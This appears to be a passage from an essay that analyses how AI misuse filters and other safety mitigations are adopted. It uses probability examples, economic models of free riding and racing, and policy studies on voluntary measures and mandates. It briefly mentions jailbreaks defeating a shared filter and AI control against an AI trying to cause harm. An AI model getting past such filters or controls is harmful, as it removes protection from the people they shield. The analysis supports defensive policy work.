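Weak barriers work better against attackers who need to make money from many victims. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a Microsoft research report, argues that most internet users come to no harm each year, even though many have poor security, because an attack on millions of people has to be profitable on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but learning a million dogs' names would cost more than the accounts are worth. Similarly, a weak filter could make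 bulk fraud unprofitable and still fail to stop someone who wants one set of instructions for a weapon.

### When one failure is enough

For some harms, such as the release of a pandemic pathogen, a single failure may be a catastrophe. What matters then is the chance that at least one deployer fails. If each deployer *i* has a risk *r*ᵢ and a mitigation of strength *s*ᵢ (zero if it has none), and failures are independent, that chance is:

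*P* = 1 − (1 − *r*₁(1 − *s*₁)) × (1 − *r*₂(1 − *s*₂)) × …

If ten deployers each have an independent 5% risk of failure without protection, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40.1%. The strong mitigation lowers one deployer's risk to 0.5%, which reduces that chance to 37.3%. The weak one lowers the risk at eight deployers to 2.5% each, which reduces it to 26.3%.

The weak mitigation still reduces the risk of catastrophe more, but both mitigations reduce it less than the simple formula implies. The weak one reduces it by 34% instead of 40%, and the strong one by 7% instead of 9%. The formula overstates the reduction much more when the deployers are more dangerous. If each had a 50% risk of causing a catastrophe, using the weak mitigation at eight of them would lower the overall risk only from 99.9% to 97.5%.

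The ranking reverses if one deployer accounts for nearly all the risk, for example because it runs a far more capable model than the others. In the second column of the table, that deployer has a 35% risk and the other nine have 0.5% each.

| | Ten deployers at 5% | One at 35%, nine at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 40.1% | 37.9% |
| Strong mitigation at one deployer | 37.3% | 7.8% (at the riskiest) |
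| Weak mitigation at eight deployers | 26.3% | 36.6% (not at the riskiest) |

Even if the eight included the riskiest deployer, the weak mitigation would lower the chance only to 19.7%. The simple formula ranks the two mitigations correctly if the researcher uses coverage. The riskiest deployer accounts for about 89% of the risk, so the strong mitigation there prevents about 80% of expected failures, while the weak one at eight of the others prevents 5%. Using uptake instead, which is 10% for the strong mitigation and 80% for the weak one, would have led to the wrong choice.

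The assumption that failures are independent also favours the weak mitigation. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) warns that different safety techniques may share the same weaknesses and so fail together. Eight deployers running the same filter are even more exposed to this. If someone finds a jailbreak that defeats the filter, all eight return to a 5% risk at once, and the chance of catastrophe goes back to 40.1%.

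### Total effort and the weakest link

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* examines how people's efforts combine when they all depend on one system, using the analogy of a city wall. The city's safety depends on the builders' combined work in the total-effort case and on the wall's lowest point in the weakest-link case.

In his model, each person gains a value *v* if the system works and pays *c* for each unit of effort. When reliability depends on total effort, the person with the highest ratio of *v* to *c* wants the most protection and does all the work, and everyone else relies on that person. When reliability depends on the weakest link, nobody gains by making more effort than the person who makes the least, so the person with the lowest ratio sets the level for everyone. If people's costs differ, adding more people makes a total-effort system more reliable but a weakest-link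 system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone very reluctant.

Accidents are close to the total-effort case, since each deployer that installs a mitigation reduces the total number of accidents whatever the others do. Misuse is closer to the weakest-link case when the attacker can choose among equally capable models. The strong mitigation at 10% coverage and the weak one at 80% may then both prevent almost no misuse, because the attacker can switch to an unprotected model. In that case, the researcher has to design for the most reluctant deployer or find a way to make the mitigation compulsory. Most misuse falls between these cases, because the unprotected models are often less capable or harder to use.

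Varian also adds an attacker to the model. If protecting the system costs the defender little relative to what it would lose, and attacking costs the attacker a lot relative to what it would gain, the attacker gives up. If the reverse is true, the defender has to put in as much effort as it can and the attacker keeps attacking. A reluctant deployer is badly placed when most of the harm would fall on outsiders, because it has little to lose.

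### What a developer will pay for

*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, by Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how developers might choose among mitigations. In his model, a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, and picks the mitigations that reduce the most risk per unit of usefulness lost. People who want more safety can invent techniques that lose less usefulness or reduce more risk, or they can persuade the developer to give up more usefulness.

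Suppose a developer will accept a 5% slowdown in its work. One measure removes 40% of the risk but causes the full 5% slowdown. Three others each remove 20% of whatever risk remains and cause a 1% slowdown each. The three small measures together remove more risk than the large one, 49%, with only a 3% slowdown. If a researcher then reduces the large measure's slowdown from 5% to 2%, the developer can adopt all four and remove 69% of the risk.

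Shlegeris thinks the model fits two kinds of developer. One shares the researcher's concerns but is in a hurry, perhaps because a less careful competitor is a year behind. The other cares less about the risk but will make concessions up to a limit, for instance to valued employees who might otherwise resign. If those employees understand the risks, they will ask for the measures that reduce risk the most within that limit.

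The model fails when the pressure comes from people who don't share the developer's beliefs, such as regulators, the public or badly informed staff. The developer then looks for the cheapest way to satisfy them, which may not be the cheapest way to reduce risk. Adoption depends partly on whether outsiders can understand the request and check compliance. Anyone with a suitable detector can test whether an image generator adds a watermark, but outsiders can't easily tell how a classifier inside a company's service works. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards.

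If a rule capped each company's total risk, companies could choose the cheapest way to comply. But Shlegeris doubts that governments will set a meaningful cap, and if they do, he expects companies' risk assessments to be inaccurate. He therefore values measures that work even when a company is not very sincere about them. He favours AI control, which aims to prevent harm even if the AI is trying to cause it, partly because outsiders can evaluate control more reliably than alignment.

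His essay makes an argument but has no data on what companies have adopted. He still thinks a few employees installing techniques that demand little of the company could prevent a lot of harm, but he now puts more weight on getting companies to accept greater burdens. For a researcher with limited time, the choice between these strategies depends mainly on who will decide on adoption. An engineer inside the company will care about delay and false positives, while a regulator will also need a test.

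### What competition does to the budget

A developer's rivals also affect how much it will spend on safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who divide their computing between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning the race, and more safety lowers the chance of a disaster that would hurt everyone. Their equations are:

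*p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^β

*s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^α × *p*^(−θ)

Here *p* is performance, *s* is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster, and *X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the computing used for each. *A*, *B*, α and β describe how productive that computing is. The number θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves, so a high θ means a high alignment tax.

If a developer doubles both kinds of spending, *s* changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 19% when θ is 0.5 and fall by 16% when θ is 1.5. So for identical developers, cheaper computing improves safety only when θ is low. A mitigation that stays cheap as models improve would lower θ and might do more good in the long run than a stronger one whose cost keeps rising.

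Subsidizing one careful developer can backfire in this model. A modest subsidy may lead its rivals to cut corners on safety to keep up, although a large enough one lets the careful developer win the race and still spend heavily on safety. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the research, Jensen suggests that conditional support, such as a discount on computing for developers that pass a safety audit, would probably be better.

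More competitors also tend to mean less safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when more firms divide a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed. Above a certain number, firms race even though each expects to lose on average from building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental tasks at least as well as people). According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, they keep racing because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part. The paper's model also suggests that rivals would slow down if one firm could convincingly commit to caution.

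Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much one firm's caution would reduce the risk of catastrophe. In his main scenario, three labs race and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule limiting how much computing all three use to advance capabilities would reduce it to 6%. If only one lab followed the rule, the other two would slow down somewhat and the chance would fall to 57%. That is about 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

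Gan also finds that labs use some of the benefit of better safety research to go faster. In one case, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if labs kept their old pace. Because they speed up, the risk falls only to 66%, so about a quarter of the benefit is lost. A mitigation's strength in a test would overstate its effect if deployers responded by taking more risk elsewhere.

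These percentages depend on assumptions. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and also tried 25%. The models also concern how fast to build the most advanced AI. A company deciding whether to run a filter that adds 1% to its computing bill has much less to fear from competitors, so a very cheap mitigation may spread without a common rule.

### Does a weak default become a floor?

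People who favour an adoptable mitigation often hope to strengthen it later. Microsoft strengthened its login check this way, and PyTorch did the same with restricted file loading. An early version gives deployers time to repair old software and developers a chance to fix false positives. But many websites adopted loose policies under Content Security Policy, and most of those policies have not been tightened.

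A weak measure could make people think the problem is solved. *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, by Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, asked people which climate policies they would introduce. When a carbon tax was the only option, 70.3% supported it. Support was much lower when they could also choose to make green electricity the default. Carnegie Mellon University, where two of the researchers worked, reports that this drop disappeared when people learned how little the default would achieve, and that they were still just as willing to support the default.

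Voluntary action by companies can have the same effect. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2017) reports experiments in which voters, environmental activists and government officials all became less interested in strict regulation after learning of fairly modest voluntary programmes, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. This is awkward for adoptable mitigations, because a weak measure prevents the most harm when nearly everyone uses it, which is also when it is most likely to reduce demand for a stronger one.

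These experiments measured opinions about environmental policy, so they don't show that a voluntary measure has ever prevented a law on AI. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical study, finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delay. A current example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. Gan describes it as a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, with no penalties. According to its text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time, so the accord could become either a first step towards regulation or a reason to put it off.

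A weak default may delay a mandate for a stronger mitigation, and a researcher can include that delay in the calculation. Suppose the mandate would otherwise arrive in three years and prevent 85% of harm each year, while the default would prevent 40% a year until then. Over the three years, the default prevents 3 × 40% = 120% of one year's harm. Each year of delay allows an additional 85% − 40% = 45% of a year's harm. The default therefore does more good than harm unless it delays the mandate by more than 120 ÷ 45 ≈ 2.7 years. If models become more dangerous every year, the acceptable delay is shorter because more of the harm falls in later years. If no mandate is likely, the researcher can leave delay out of the calculation.

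A weak default is more likely to be strengthened later when the organisation that sets it can also see how well it works and raise it, as Microsoft could. When nobody has that control, the researcher should be more worried that the default will displace stronger measures. In either case, the carbon tax experiment suggests stating plainly how much harm the default fails to prevent, since this preserved support for the stronger policy without reducing support for the weaker one.

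### Choices at release

The researcher may be able to offer two versions: a default that is easy to adopt and a strict option for deployers who want more protection. For example, the strict option might prevent 90% of the harm where it is used, and the default 50%. If deployers responsible for 10% of the risk choose the strict option and those responsible for another 70% use the default, the two versions together prevent 9% + 35% = 44% of all harm. If all of these deployers used the default, it would prevent 40%.

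Deployers who would have accepted the strict version may settle for the default. This matters little if they are typical deployers. But in the example with one very risky deployer, moving that deployer from the strong mitigation to the weak one would raise the chance of catastrophe from 7.8% to 21.1%. The researcher should approach the riskiest deployers directly about the strict version rather than wait for them to find it in the settings.

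Offering more than two tiers may make sense when there are several kinds of deployer. A hobbyist running a small model, a company with a customer service bot, and a laboratory serving a powerful model to millions of people face different risks and can tolerate different amounts of friction. Each tier needs its own name and a clear description of what it stops.

Publishing figures on the mitigation's drawbacks would help deployers choose among the tiers. The most useful are the extra computing it needs, the delay users notice, and the false positive rates on ordinary requests and on those from specialists such as doctors or security analysts. The researcher should also report how the mitigation's strength changes when an attacker can try repeatedly. *The Perils of Agency* found that immature risk assessment methods and a shortage of established, reliable controls held back agent developers,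 so figures like these could make a new mitigation easier to trust.

Results from one product may not apply to another. In an update on safeguards, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that their effectiveness varies between settings and that developers often apply them inconsistently. A report-only mode would let each deployer count false positives on its own traffic. The researcher can also supply a short test that sends a few harmful requests and checks whether the filter stops them.

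Building the mitigation into a tool that deployers already use can reach more of them than persuading them one at a time. If the maintainers of a popular library or hosting service turn it on, their users get it with the next update. But the maintainers can also turn it off for everyone, so the friction it causes them matters as much as the friction it causes deployers. The researcher could reduce the maintainers' friction by writing the integration, fixing what it breaks and promising to maintain it for a few years. Academic careers seldom reward this work, so funders may need to pay for it separately.

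Seeking a mandate makes most sense when misusers can easily switch systems, or when a deployer would lose money on a mitigation that benefits society. Varian's analysis suggests that the form of the law should depend on the problem. In the total-effort case, the law can require the party that can prevent failures at the lowest cost to pay for everyone else's losses. In the weakest-link case, that rule does not generally produce enough effort from everyone, so courts need to set a standard of care and hold liable only those who fall below it.

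Such a standard has to be something an inspector can check. For a misuse filter, it could require blocking a minimum share of attacks in an independent laboratory's test, and limit false positives so that companies can't pass by refusing everything. The laboratory would have to keep changing the attacks, or companies would build filters that block the ones in the test and few others.
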